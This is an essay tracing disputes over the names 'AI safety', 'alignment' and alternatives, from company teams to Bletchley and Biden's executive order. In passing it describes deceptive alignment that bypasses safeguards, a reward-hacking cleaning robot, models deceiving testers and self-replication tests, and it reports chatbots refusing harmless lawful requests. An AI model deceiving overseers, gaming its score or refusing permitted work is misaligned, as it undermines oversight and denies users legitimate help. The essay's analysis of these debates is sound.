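The two kinds of work remained more separate inside OpenAI than they appear in the system card. Leike and Ryan Lowe led the Alignment team's work on InstructGPT. Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's early content rules, was head of trust and safety from early 2022 until mid-2023. He did the ordinary work of that profession, adapted to a chatbot.

OpenAI then reorganized its teams by how far off the danger was. In July 2023 it set up Superalignment, under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. In October it announced Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry, to test new models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Safety Systems team dealt with misuse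 of current models and products such as ChatGPT. By December OpenAI was presenting all three as parts of one safety effort, so someone who worked on "safety at OpenAI" might be studying either spam or how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, after both its leaders left.

Google's names came from a different tradition, and it used the term "responsible AI" more often than "AI safety" for its products. After employees protested against its military work in 2018, it published a set of AI principles, and a Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against them. Separate groups researched AI ethics and handled abuse on Google's services. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had its own researchers working on the long-term safety of AGI.

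Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation team into Trust and Safety in early 2024. That February, Google DeepMind also formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, which covered AGI as well as more immediate concerns such as bad medical advice and child safety in Google's chatbots.

### How companies use the word in public

For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and ended up with 75 documents. Of these, 38 were updates such as blog posts about new policies, 28 were opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 were help pages or research. De and Lima developed a list of codes using samples of the documents, and De then applied it to all 75. The collection ended in July 2025, after the period when the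 meanings merged, but it includes OpenAI's description of the months it spent making GPT-4 safer.

The companies described safety as responsibility, governance and risk management, and under risk they combined the meanings much as the GPT-4 system card had. Anthropic mentioned a model's flattery of users and its "stated desire for power" in the same phrase. The risks Google described ranged from bias and misinformation to deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its aims conflict with its instructions and bypasses the safeguards. Google also used a cleaning robot as an example, this time one that hides dirt under the carpet.

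De and colleagues focus more on power than on vocabulary. They found that companies described responsibility as shared among themselves, users and governments, but seldom made clear who would answer for harm that had already happened. The companies presented safety as a process that never finishes, which justified releasing products gradually and learning from what went wrong. Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation made AI seem dangerous but manageable, and made the companies seem like the natural ones to manage it. When they asked for regulation, they wanted it to be light, or "surgical" in Anthropic's word.

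These findings are plausible, but they depend on how the researchers interpreted the texts. The search terms also brought in documents that may not mention safety at all, so the study can't show how often companies used the word to mean content moderation and how often they meant preventing catastrophe. De and colleagues also define safety broadly, to include inclusion, equitable access and accountability, and they cite critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Someone who, like Yudkowsky, wanted separate names could read the same 75 documents and object instead that a term for preventing disaster had been stretched to cover bias and data handling.

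## Researchers' attempts to rename their work, 2020–2026

Yudkowsky and others wanted separate names. Researchers who feared that AI could cause human extinction began looking for another term before ChatGPT existed, and by 2026 they and their critics had tried at least half a dozen. Specialists still use a few of them, but none has replaced "AI safety".

### "Existential safety" and "AGI safety"

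Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, named the goal of preventing human extinction "existential safety". They defined it to exclude other outcomes that philosophers call existential, such as a civilisation that survives but stagnates, partly to avoid arguing about what a good future would be. They thought extinction was something concrete that nearly everyone wanted to avoid.

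Critch and Krueger had noticed that researchers seldom wrote about extinction in technical papers. Most work that might help prevent it also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tended to explain their work through those. Critch and Krueger wanted to keep that connection, so they used "existential safety" to name a goal whose methods could be shared with other research. A method that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians might also help control a much more powerful system, but it might fail there and leave people falsely reassured. Even fairness and accountability, which people often didn't count as safety, could become matters of human survival if AI gained enough influence over the world.

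In the same paper, Critch and Krueger replaced "alignment" with "delegation". They compared the simplest case to a chief executive, Alice, handing work to an employee, Bob. She has to understand what he can do, tell him what she wants, and be able to cancel his access to the building if he behaves erratically. "Alignment" describes this case well enough, but its meaning is less clear when one system serves several people who disagree, or when many systems interact. An October 2020 blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, supported both "existential safety" and "delegation". "Delegation" did not catch on, and Krueger himself went back to writing about "alignment".

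No single person introduced the term "AGI safety." Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the researcher Samuel Bowman used it interchangeably with "AI safety" in a 2022 overview of the field, while admitting that "AI safety" was vague and could have other meanings. The weakness of "AGI safety" is that it specifies a kind of system rather than a kind of harm. Critch and Krueger argued that AI could cause extinction without ever matching human intelligence. In one of their scenarios, no program needs to be able to do everything a person can, but companies run entirely by software outcompete human businesses in finance, manufacturing and mining until they trade mostly with one another and people have nothing left to bargain with.

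The term "AGI safety" can also leave out misuse. People who work on nuclear weapons safety try to prevent accidental detonations, not a launch that a president has ordered. If "AGI safety" works the same way, a terrorist who used a perfectly obedient AGI to kill everyone would not have caused a failure of AGI safety.

Krueger later shortened "existential safety" to "AI x-safety", which he uses for the community of people who think AI might destroy the world. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls his time as a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed the AI Security Institute. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, called his field AI safety, without "existential". This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the longer term helped two colleagues tell their subjects apart. It did not change what Gal called his own field,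 and he had every right to the shorter name.

### A complaint about censorship, September 2022

Critch and Krueger foresaw some of the later trouble. Among the things that could stop people from dealing with existential risk, they listed alarmism, where too many unreasonable warnings have a "cry wolf" effect, and politicisation, where opinions on the risk split along party lines as they have on climate change. They were thinking of warnings about extinction, and did not mention that people might turn against the subject because chatbots refused harmless requests.

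Yitz (2022) discussed that possibility in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The post appeared on 23 September 2022, about two months before the launch of ChatGPT, and objected to companies that blocked users' requests and presented this as safety. Yitz, who had some background in public relations, suspected that the companies mainly wanted to protect themselves from liability. Yitz argued that if they believed a capability was dangerous, they would not release the model, since someone else would soon copy it without the restrictions.

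Yitz objected for three reasons. First, censors have a bad record, from Hollywood's Hays Code, which kept anti-Nazi films from being made, to a Chinese image generator that rejected the word "democracy". Second, filters hide faults. A model that can still produce a harmful answer is not aligned just because the user never sees it, and developers may overlook problems that outsiders cannot observe. Third, calling this work "AI safety" damaged the reputation of people trying to prevent extinction. Yitz partly blamed those people, because many outsiders saw OpenAI as their representative, and OpenAI was best known for safety measures such as releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages and banning realistic faces from DALL·E.

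The evidence for reputational damage was weak. Yitz offered five tweets, chosen more or less at random from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". One commenter pointed out that all five had fewer than 1,000 likes, and another said he could find two tweets with the opposite view for each hostile one.

The most popular reply about the name itself came from a user called Raemon, who had recently learned that "safety" was already a term of art at platforms such as YouTube. There, "trust and safety" covered things like pornography and racism. Raemon thought the two meanings had become mixed up mostly by accident, though some newcomers to the field were also blurring them, either from confusion or because nearer-term problems seemed more tractable. This explanation fits the separate history of trust and safety better than the idea that somebody had taken over the word. Raemon advised people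 to stop using "safety" for existential or technical work.

A user called mlinksva proposed "security" instead, as a more prestigious word backed by a more relevant body of knowledge. Another, niplav, replied that boat security means stopping people from stealing the boat, while boat safety means stopping them from falling off, and that alignment was closer to safety. Vaniver answered that with advanced AI "the boat is thinking", so the adversary is part of the system. Most of the arguments researchers had about "AI security" three years later had already appeared in this exchange.

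Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, denied that any of this mattered. He said people who did interesting things would always attract hostile comments, and that reading them was a distraction. He pointed out that LessWrong had not written the companies' press releases. When Yitz replied that politicians care about public perception and might avoid a field with a reputation for partisan censorship, Pace told him to give up on winning over politicians. Daniel Paleka, another commenter, asked who would understand both kinds of work, dislike moderation, sympathise with preventing extinction, and still confuse the two.

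Few people would fit that description, but others could be confused too. Someone who knew nothing about extinction research and had met "AI safety" only as a chatbot's refusal could easily dismiss the whole subject, and that person might hold political power. Yitz had the better argument here, despite the weak evidence. Pace was right, however, that researchers could not fix the problem by choosing their words more carefully, because companies wrote the words that most people read. Those companies had their own reasons to be cautious. Paul Tiplady, another commenter, mentioned the racist tweets that trolls had coaxed out of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the press coverage of biased models.

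Yitz also suggested that keeping sexual images out of a model's training data would feel less oppressive to users than blocking their prompts. That November, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on images filtered this way. Users noticed that the new version seemed worse at drawing people, and many were angry.

### Christiano's worry and Casper's reply

In December 2022, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, which mentioned the reaction to Stable Diffusion 2.0. He used "alignment" to mean only the technical task of getting an AI system to try to do what its designer wants. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%, which he considered high enough to obsess over. He was glad to test methods on existing chatbots and was particularly interested in training models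 to be honest. But he feared that if companies presented very inoffensive chatbots as the great successes of alignment, frustrated users would come to think that alignment meant "making AI systems inoffensive".

Christiano wanted people to judge alignment methods separately from their uses. If alignment worked, each company could decide whether its chatbot wrote erotica, customers would choose between the chatbots, and legislators would set limits. He said his role as an alignment researcher did not include pushing for any of those decisions, except to oppose deploying any system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

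One reader said the backlash had already begun, and that the filtering of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had led someone he knew of to buy a machine with four powerful processors for retraining models. Another complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each bigger parts of the work on ChatGPT than political correctness. InstructGPT's published results support him, since training improved its accuracy far more than its performance on bias tests. But users complain about refusals and seldom notice when a model has learned to avoid false statements.

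A harder objection was that alignment might deserve some of the hostility. If only a few companies could afford to build the best systems, making those systems do what their designers wanted would give the designers a lot of power, including power over opinion. Christiano answered that people who feared this should oppose the applications, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody could control AI. That seems a good reason to want alignment, but a less convincing reason for the public to separate the technique from the policy, because the same training that prevents a dangerous action also enforces a company's views on what is offensive.

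Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, called his *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* "a reply but not an objection". He agreed that users' anger at chatbots could spread to alignment, but thought Christiano's emphasis was wrong. His examples of near-term problems included self-driving cars, recommender systems, AI weapons, unemployment, bias and the misuse of image generators. He argued that these problems mattered in themselves and that solving them would produce tools and laws useful against larger dangers. A recommender system, for instance, has to work out what people want rather than what they click on. Laws on discriminatory software or faked pictures would define harm, provide remedies and create bureaucratic obstacles to releasing risky systems.

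Casper also thought the existential-risk community had unnecessary enemies. He believed its dismissal of near-term work had harmed its reputation much more than inoffensive chatbots would. He called this "overwhelmingly clear", but his evidence was a number of conversations with outsiders who felt dismissed. Commenters disagreed, also relying on their own impressions. They said the people worth influencing were the engineers building AI, many of whom regarded bias researchers as "annoying scolds", so an alliance with those researchers would do more harm than good.

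Christiano accepted most of Casper's argument about shared methods but gave a reason for distinguishing the goals. He was studying how to detect when a model produces a normal-looking answer for abnormal reasons. Anyone who assumed he was trying to make self-driving cars safer would find his approach bizarre and judge the research by the wrong standard. This is probably the best argument for separate names, because it applies even if nobody is hostile.

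Later events partly bore out both men. Krueger wrote in 2026 that people had conflated "AI safety" with wokeness, and that the Trump administration and technology interests had used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thought early work on racial and gender bias in chatbots had made this easier. Christiano had feared a similar chain of events, but the damage fell mainly on "safety" rather than "alignment". Casper was right that critics on the other side mattered too. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in 2023, attacked alignment research for serving private companies, above all OpenAI. Krueger imagines future historians puzzling over how AI ethicists mistook safety researchers for accelerationists (people who want AI developed as fast as possible), while accelerationists mistook them for ethicists and the safety researchers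 wanted to be friends with both.

Christiano and Casper can both be right because they were worried about different audiences. Closer ties with bias researchers might have won over some academics while confirming the suspicions of people who already thought "safety" meant progressive politics, so no choice of words could have pleased both groups.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism", "aimability" and "goalcraft"

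Yudkowsky complained that "AI safety" had come to mean short-term, fundable topics that appealed to the academic left. He promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name for the attempt to stop AI from killing everyone, and no company would want to use that name for a content filter. His own institute published a post in March 2023 about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" (MIRI, 2023), and the brackets suggest that even its readers needed the term explained.

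The name is hard to dilute, because nobody could claim that removing slurs from a chatbot prevents everyone's death. But it sounds like a joke and is too strange for a government department or a university. It also describes a result that nobody opposes, so an outsider learns little from it about what the researchers do. Researchers who thought AI might kill a very large number of people, but not everyone, had a further reason to avoid the name. Because the group had not agreed on a name, critics often called its members "doomers". One critic said he would stop if they settled on an alternative.

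The terms "aimability" and "goalcraft" were an attempt to clarify "alignment" by dividing it in two. Aimability is the ability to make an AI system do what its developer or user intends, whether or not that is good. Goalcraft is the study of which goals would lead to the best results. Their proponent argued that almost all technical work on alignment was really about aimability, which offered quick, measurable results, and that goalcraft was easy to neglect because it had no name. He ran polls on Twitter and found people fairly evenly divided over which of the two "alignment" meant. The respondents were self-selected, but their disagreement shows that the term was ambiguous.

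The distinction is useful for chatbots. Whether a model reliably follows a rule against erotica is a question of aimability, and whether the rule is sensible is a question of goalcraft. Many complaints about refusals are about the rule itself. But goalcraft includes most of ethics and politics, which few AI researchers had any special claim to settle. Neither word spread, though Krueger made a similar distinction in 2026 between intent alignment and value alignment.

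### "AI security" and "responsible AI"

These terms stayed within a small community, whereas "AI security" and "responsible AI" already had established uses. Lin and colleagues use "security" for protection against intentional harm and "safety" for protection against unintentional harm. They objected to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, because it used "safety" to cover malicious use as well. By their definitions, a medical system that protects patients' data from hackers but gives biased diagnoses is secure but unsafe.

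They therefore did not intend "security" as a new name for the whole field, though Krueger says that some people rebranded their work as "AI security" once "AI safety" had become politically awkward. As a replacement, "security" leaves out the danger that preoccupied Yudkowsky, Christiano and Krueger, a system that pursues the wrong goals without any attacker. Vaniver's argument that the boat is thinking could extend the term to this danger by treating the system itself as the adversary. But Lin and colleagues define the adversary as a person or group trying to exploit the system, so anyone who used "AI security" in the broader sense would have to explain it each time.

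Andrew Ng, who had compared long-term worries about AI to overpopulation on Mars, wanted a different word because he disagreed with the researchers about the danger. In his February 2025 letter *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, he welcomed US vice-president J. D. Vance's statement at a Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ng argued that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, but that its applications can be either. He wanted to stop sexual deepfakes, addictive products and unsafe medical advice, and thought "responsible AI" rightly put the duty on the people who build and use applications.

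Ng's argument depends on AI being like a laptop. He conceded that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot, because of how its makers built it. A chatbot that only answers questions may be more like a laptop. A program that plans, runs code and hands tasks to copies of itself, as GPT-4 did in ARC's tests, looks more like the aeroplane, because it may do something that neither its developer nor its user chose. The term "responsible AI" therefore assumes an answer to the question that catastrophic-risk researchers are investigating. It caught on more easily than the other labels because companies such as Google already used it.

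### Why the new names failed

The table applies these labels, as their supporters define them, to three cases: a user asks a chatbot for an ethnic slur, a user asks for help with a pathogen, and a model deceives the people testing it.

| Label | Ethnic slur | Help with a pathogen | Model that deceives its testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety, AI notkilleveryoneism | No | Only if it could kill everyone | Only if the model could bring about extinction |
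| AGI safety | No | No, if the term covers only accidents | Yes, if the model has broadly human abilities |
| Aimability | Whether the chatbot obeys its maker's rule | Whether the chatbot obeys its maker's rule | Yes |
| Goalcraft | Whether the rule is a good one | Whether the rule is a good one | No |
| AI security | Only if the user tricks the chatbot | Only if the user tricks the chatbot | No |
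| Responsible AI | Yes | Yes | Hardly, because Ng locates harm in applications |

None of these names covers all the work of a company whose staff deal with all three cases. The terms about extinction fit the pathogen case especially poorly, because the pathogen could kill millions without threatening the species. Critch and Krueger deliberately excluded weapons that AI might help people invent, but much of the catastrophic-risk testing that companies now do concerns weapons.

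Team names suggest that the new vocabulary had little effect on companies. Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI had teams called Alignment, Superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, and Google DeepMind formed one called AI Safety and Alignment. None of these names uses a label that researchers proposed after 2020. Five names are too few to measure a trend, but these were some of the best-known teams doing the work.

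"Alignment" did spread, but its meaning changed. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger traces the change to GPT-3, which became easy to use only after alignment techniques had taught it to follow instructions. A problem that most AI researchers had dismissed suddenly became central to their work. They began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what they wanted. Earlier researchers had meant getting it to want to do what they wanted, so a model that tried and failed would still count as aligned.

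Krueger reports a recent conversation with a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. In 2021 "alignment" was the more specific term, and "safety" was the broad and respectable one. By 2026 "safety" was again shorthand for existential safety in his circles, and "alignment" had become an ordinary engineering speciality. Each time a term became respectable, it seems to have become less precise. A term that helped researchers find jobs and funding attracted people with other aims, while a term too awkward for those people to borrow remained in use only on the forums.

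Krueger does not think the confusion over "AI safety" has damaged the debate very badly. He is more worried about "alignment", because he thinks its ambiguities make the situation look better than it is. When a company says its model is well aligned, it may mean only that the model seems so to the company's staff. He calls the separate problem of checking such a claim "assurance", and considers it potentially much harder. The term also leaves open whose intentions the model should follow. An AI that faithfully served a company's pursuit of profit would count as aligned but might still leave most people worse off.

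## Critics and governments define the term, 2022–2024

Researchers had argued over these names mostly among themselves. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, investors, politicians and journalists with much larger audiences began to define "AI safety". Many of them had come across the idea when a chatbot refused a request.

Complaints of bias came within days, from both directions. On 4 December Steven Piantadosi, a language researcher at Berkeley, posted a series of requests he had made to ChatGPT for short programs. When he asked for one that decided whether a person should be tortured, ChatGPT wrote code that answered yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. A reporter for The Intercept (2022) then asked for code to identify dangerous air travellers. ChatGPT sometimes refused on the grounds that such a program would be discriminatory, but wrote it after more attempts.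 Piantadosi thought OpenAI had done too little to remove prejudice.

Conservatives thought ChatGPT's restrictions went too far. Alex Epstein, who wrote a book defending fossil fuels, asked it for ten paragraphs on how using more of them would make people happier. ChatGPT replied that promoting fossil fuels went against its programming, according to The Post Millennial. In February 2023, users found that it would not write a poem praising Donald Trump, on the grounds that it gave only "neutral and informative answers", but would write one praising Joe Biden, Fortune (2023) reported.

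The most famous example that month came from Aaron Sibarium, a journalist at the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*. ChatGPT had told him that uttering a racial slur was never permissible, even if it was the only way to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb. AlterNet mocked the fuss because OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to keep its product from producing slurs. But Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who had raised money for effective-altruist causes, commented that the answer summed up what people feared about "woke institutional capture". Elon Musk replied "Concerning" to Sibarium.

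Screenshots like these are weak evidence of how a chatbot usually behaves, because the same request can get different answers on different days and people post the striking ones. But Epstein asked for a lawful opinion that many people hold, so the refusal is hard to defend. Sibarium's question is odder because it combined a rule about words with a mass killing. ChatGPT's answer was bad by almost anyone's standards, including those of researchers who wanted AI to weigh large harms sensibly. It suggests that training had taught the model a rule but not when to make exceptions.

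### What the early political tests measured

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, tried to measure ChatGPT's political lean instead of collecting examples of it. He entered the questions from online political quizzes into ChatGPT and used each quiz's scoring to classify the answers. He posted his first results on 5 December, and UnHerd (2022) reported them two days later. In Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, Rozado described four quizzes, all of which placed ChatGPT on the left.

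The World's Smallest Political Quiz, one of the four, bases its result on only ten statements, five about personal freedom and five about economic freedom. Agreement earns 20 points, "maybe" 10 and disagreement none, so each half gives a score from 0 to 100. A chatbot that agreed with all five personal statements and disagreed with all five economic ones would score 100 and 0, putting it in the left-hand corner of the chart. One that answered "maybe" throughout would score 50 and 50 and be classed as a centrist. Changing one answer moves a score by 10 or 20 points.

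The results therefore depend heavily on whether the chatbot takes a side, and Rozado often added "please choose one of the following" to make it do so. When he repeated the tests on 24 December, the answers looked more neutral, and he credited OpenAI with a correction. He soon withdrew that credit. The Decoder reported that 14 of 15 tests of the 9 January version found left-leaning views.

These tests measured which option ChatGPT picked when someone pressed it to choose. That is a real property of the model, but it may differ from what a user gets by asking it to explain tax policy. The quizzes also impose their own categories. In the Marginal Revolution post *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen looked at Rozado's results and said he would rather call the chatbot "pro-Western".

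The cause of the lean was also unclear. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Good Morning America that some people blamed the training text because they thought most of it leaned left. The contractors who ranked answers during RLHF, and the guidelines they followed, were another possible source. Rozado (2024) later tested 24 chat models and found most of them left of centre. Five base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots, did not show the same lean. This suggests that the lean came from the later training, but the base models answered so incoherently that Rozado called this part of his results inconclusive.

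*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had already shown how easily extra training could move a model to the right. Rozado trained an OpenAI model further until it answered like a conservative, using less than $300 of computing. So by the spring of 2023 there was good evidence of a left lean, and it was cheap to change. This did not show that anyone at OpenAI had wanted the lean, and it had no bearing on whether a more capable model might escape control.

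### Musk and Andreessen, December 2022

Musk had both worries at once. On 3 December 2022 he called ChatGPT "scary good" and warned that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off, in a post that Fortune (2022) reproduced. The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* quotes him writing later that month that "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly". Responding to the refusal Epstein received about fossil fuels, he said there was "great danger in training an AI to lie".

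Elon Musk had paid for safety research in 2015, and in March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He described "woke" AI and the risk of extinction as one problem, arguing that a powerful system that had learned to say false things for political reasons would be dangerous. In April 2023 he announced a plan for "TruthGPT" and told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, since they were an interesting part of it.

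Musk is partly right, since honesty also matters to alignment researchers such as Christiano. But declining to write a poem about Trump is not a lie, and a model could be blunt on every political question while misleading the people who test it. Musk's equation of "woke" with "lie" also assumes that progressives are wrong about the facts, when much of their disagreement with conservatives is about values. His claim that a curious machine would spare people because they are interesting is a guess that nothing in ChatGPT's behaviour supports.

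Also on 3 December, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, equated "AI regulation", "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "AI censorship" in a post. Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen’s bad AI take* quotes its last sentence, "They're the same thing." Two minutes later he added that censoring AI meant censoring people. Piantadosi told The Intercept that he didn't think the word "censorship" applied to a computer program, and that there were plenty of harmful programs nobody should want to write, such as ones that commit fraud.

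Piantadosi's answer is a little too quick, because people use chatbots to write and find information, and a company's rules can limit what they write and learn. But Andreessen's post was false as a description of AI safety, because it excluded research on whether a model reports honestly on its own work, which restricts nobody's speech. The post may have looked true to people who had used ChatGPT for three days and had seen no safety measure except refusals.

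### "Why AI Will Save the World"

By the following summer, Andreessen knew that two groups were involved. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 6 June, covers five supposed risks and gives extinction and damage to society separate headings.

Andreessen borrowed his explanation of the alarm about AI from economists' accounts of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. In his account of AI, the Baptists sincerely expected disaster, while the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped regulation would shut out start-ups and open-source rivals. He also counted salaried AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers as bootleggers, since they were "paid to be doomers".

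He rejected the idea that AI could cause human extinction, mainly on the ground that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He argued that it has not evolved to fight for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He called the fear unscientific, asking what hypothesis anyone could test and how people would know they were getting into danger. He also questioned the believers' motives and compared them to an apocalyptic cult.

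The toaster argument misses what the researchers had claimed, because a cleaning robot doesn't have to be alive to cover up a mess to raise its score. Andreessen's question about testing was better, but it already had a partial answer in ARC's tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI had published in March. The tests could have found cause for alarm, but the results were reassuring. Andreessen could fairly have objected that nobody had agreed on how bad a result would have to be before a company should stop.

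Under his second heading, he wrote that fear of hate speech and misinformation had branched off from the fear of extinction and "somewhat took over" the movement. The terminology had changed with it, from "AI safety", used by people who thought AI would kill everyone, to "AI alignment", used by people who worried about harm to society. He added that the original group disliked the change and that some of them now wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

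Andreessen was right that the subject had widened and that Yudkowsky's circle resented it, but he reversed the terms. Researchers who feared extinction had adopted "alignment" as their own term, while "safety" had expanded to cover offensive speech. One of the links beside his remarks on human values leads to a page by the Future of Life Institute, which had worried about extinction since its founding. His mistake is understandable after InstructGPT, and Christiano had feared the public would make it.

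Andreessen based his argument about speech on his experience with social networks. He accepted that no platform can allow everything, since every country bans some content and almost everyone objects to child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argued that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, governments and pressure groups will demand that it remove more, which he called "an inevitability". He expected AI to matter far more than social media because it would become the control layer for everything in the world, and he told readers not to let "the thought police" suppress it.

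The worry about AI as a control layer is serious regardless of Andreessen's politics. If people get most of their information through a few companies' models, those companies' rules will shape what people find out. His claim of inevitability is much weaker. Fortune (2023) noted that he gave no specific example of AI censorship, although several had been in the news that winter. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, answered with the old legal maxim that the abuse of something is no argument against its proper use. Otherwise, he wrote, there could be no laws at all.

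Near the end, under a separate heading, Andreessen accepted a third kind of danger, that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposed using AI for defence and enforcing existing laws, which already make it a crime to create a biological weapon, though prosecuting someone after an epidemic has begun would do little to remedy the harm. He therefore had separate views on slurs, pathogens and runaway machines, a more careful position than the one in his December post.

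Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, replied a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He objected that Andreessen conflated people who feared losing control of AI with people who wanted to police what it wrote. He also thought it obviously false that builders completely control what they build, and said that a programmer like Andreessen should know that. Jacobs, who saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, made the same complaint about conflation. He pointed out that Yudkowsky, Andreessen's leading example of an extremist, "ain't exactly woke".

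Patel's charge needs some qualification, since Andreessen had discussed the two fears under separate headings and described the quarrel between them. But he did conflate the people who held them, calling both groups doomers and suspecting both of being motivated by money. He also let his dislike of social-media moderation colour the whole subject, and the essay came close to implying that the thought police were behind the warnings of extinction.

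That October, Andreessen dropped the distinction in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the manifesto as a hymn to technology and markets. Near the end, he listed names he thought had been used in a long campaign against technology, including "existential risk" and "trust and safety."

### Official definitions in the autumn of 2023

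Two weeks after the manifesto, the British and American governments each set out what they meant by AI safety. They agreed on more than their publicity suggested, but emphasised very different things.

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The organisers focused on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones then available. They were mainly concerned that attackers would misuse these models or that people would lose control of them. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were particularly concerned about biotechnology and cybersecurity.

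One session at the Bletchley summit did deal with the effects of frontier AI on society, including discrimination and elections, and the signatories agreed that fairness, privacy and bias mitigation needed attention. Because "safety" is a separate item in the same list, the drafters evidently did not think it already included the others. More than 100 campaigners and organisations, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

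Vice-President Kamala Harris answered a similar complaint on the summit's opening day, in a speech at the US embassy in London. She began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which people often called existential threats. Then she described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit pictures and a father jailed after a biased face-recognition match. She said governments had to consider "the full spectrum of AI risk" to define AI safety.

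Her examples are real harms, and a government has a duty to deal with them. But she shifted the meaning of "existential" from the survival of the species to a disaster in one person's life, so extinction researchers lost the one adjective they had chosen to set their subject apart. A listener could agree with every policy in the speech and still want separate words for the two kinds of harm.

President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, signed on 30 October, put both subjects into one document but into different parts of it. In the part on safety and security, the order obliged companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and converting the units gives

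3,640 × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ calculations,

so the threshold was about 320 times higher. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set it at 10²³. Companies above the line had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests by people trying to make it misbehave. Until officials wrote fuller guidance, the order listed which results to report: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting flaws in software, influencing events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

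The provisions on equity and civil rights came three parts later and dealt with decisions about people. Officials were to write guidance for landlords who screen tenants by computer and for federal contractors who use computers in hiring, and to study the use of AI in policing and sentencing. The provisions set no rules for what a chatbot could say about politics. The order's definition of testing did cover both subjects, since it included a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as for dangerous misuse.

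| | Bletchley Declaration | Harris's speech | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI? | Mainly the most capable general-purpose models | Any system that harms someone | Any, with reporting rules for the largest models |
| Catastrophic risk | The main subject | One end of a spectrum | The reason for the reporting rules |
| Bias | One of several other matters needing attention | Part of AI safety | A separate part on equity and civil rights |
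| Force | None | None | Binding on federal agencies and on companies that had to report |

Alondra Nelson, who defended a broad meaning, later contrasted Harris's speech with Britain's narrower approach. The contrast is fair for the summit's agenda, but Britain's published definition of AI safety at the time was nearly as broad as Harris's, covering physical, psychological and economic harms to anyone from an individual to the whole world. Britain did narrow the work, directing its new AI Safety Institute to advanced models. By Albergotti's account, the mandate of the American institute that Harris announced in London ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

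The order therefore separated the subjects more carefully than the other two texts did, but it was the easiest to attack as a whole because it had one title and one signature, and few people read the definitions. In December 2023, at a rally in Iowa, Trump promised to cancel it and, in the same sentence, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech.

### Gemini's founding fathers

In February 2024, critics got a better example than any refused poem from Google's chatbot Gemini, which had recently begun generating images of people. Users who requested America's founding fathers got black and Native American men in eighteenth-century dress, and a request for German soldiers of 1943 produced a black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Gemini also produced female popes and non-white Vikings. Other users reported that it refused to show white couples or families but readily drew black ones.

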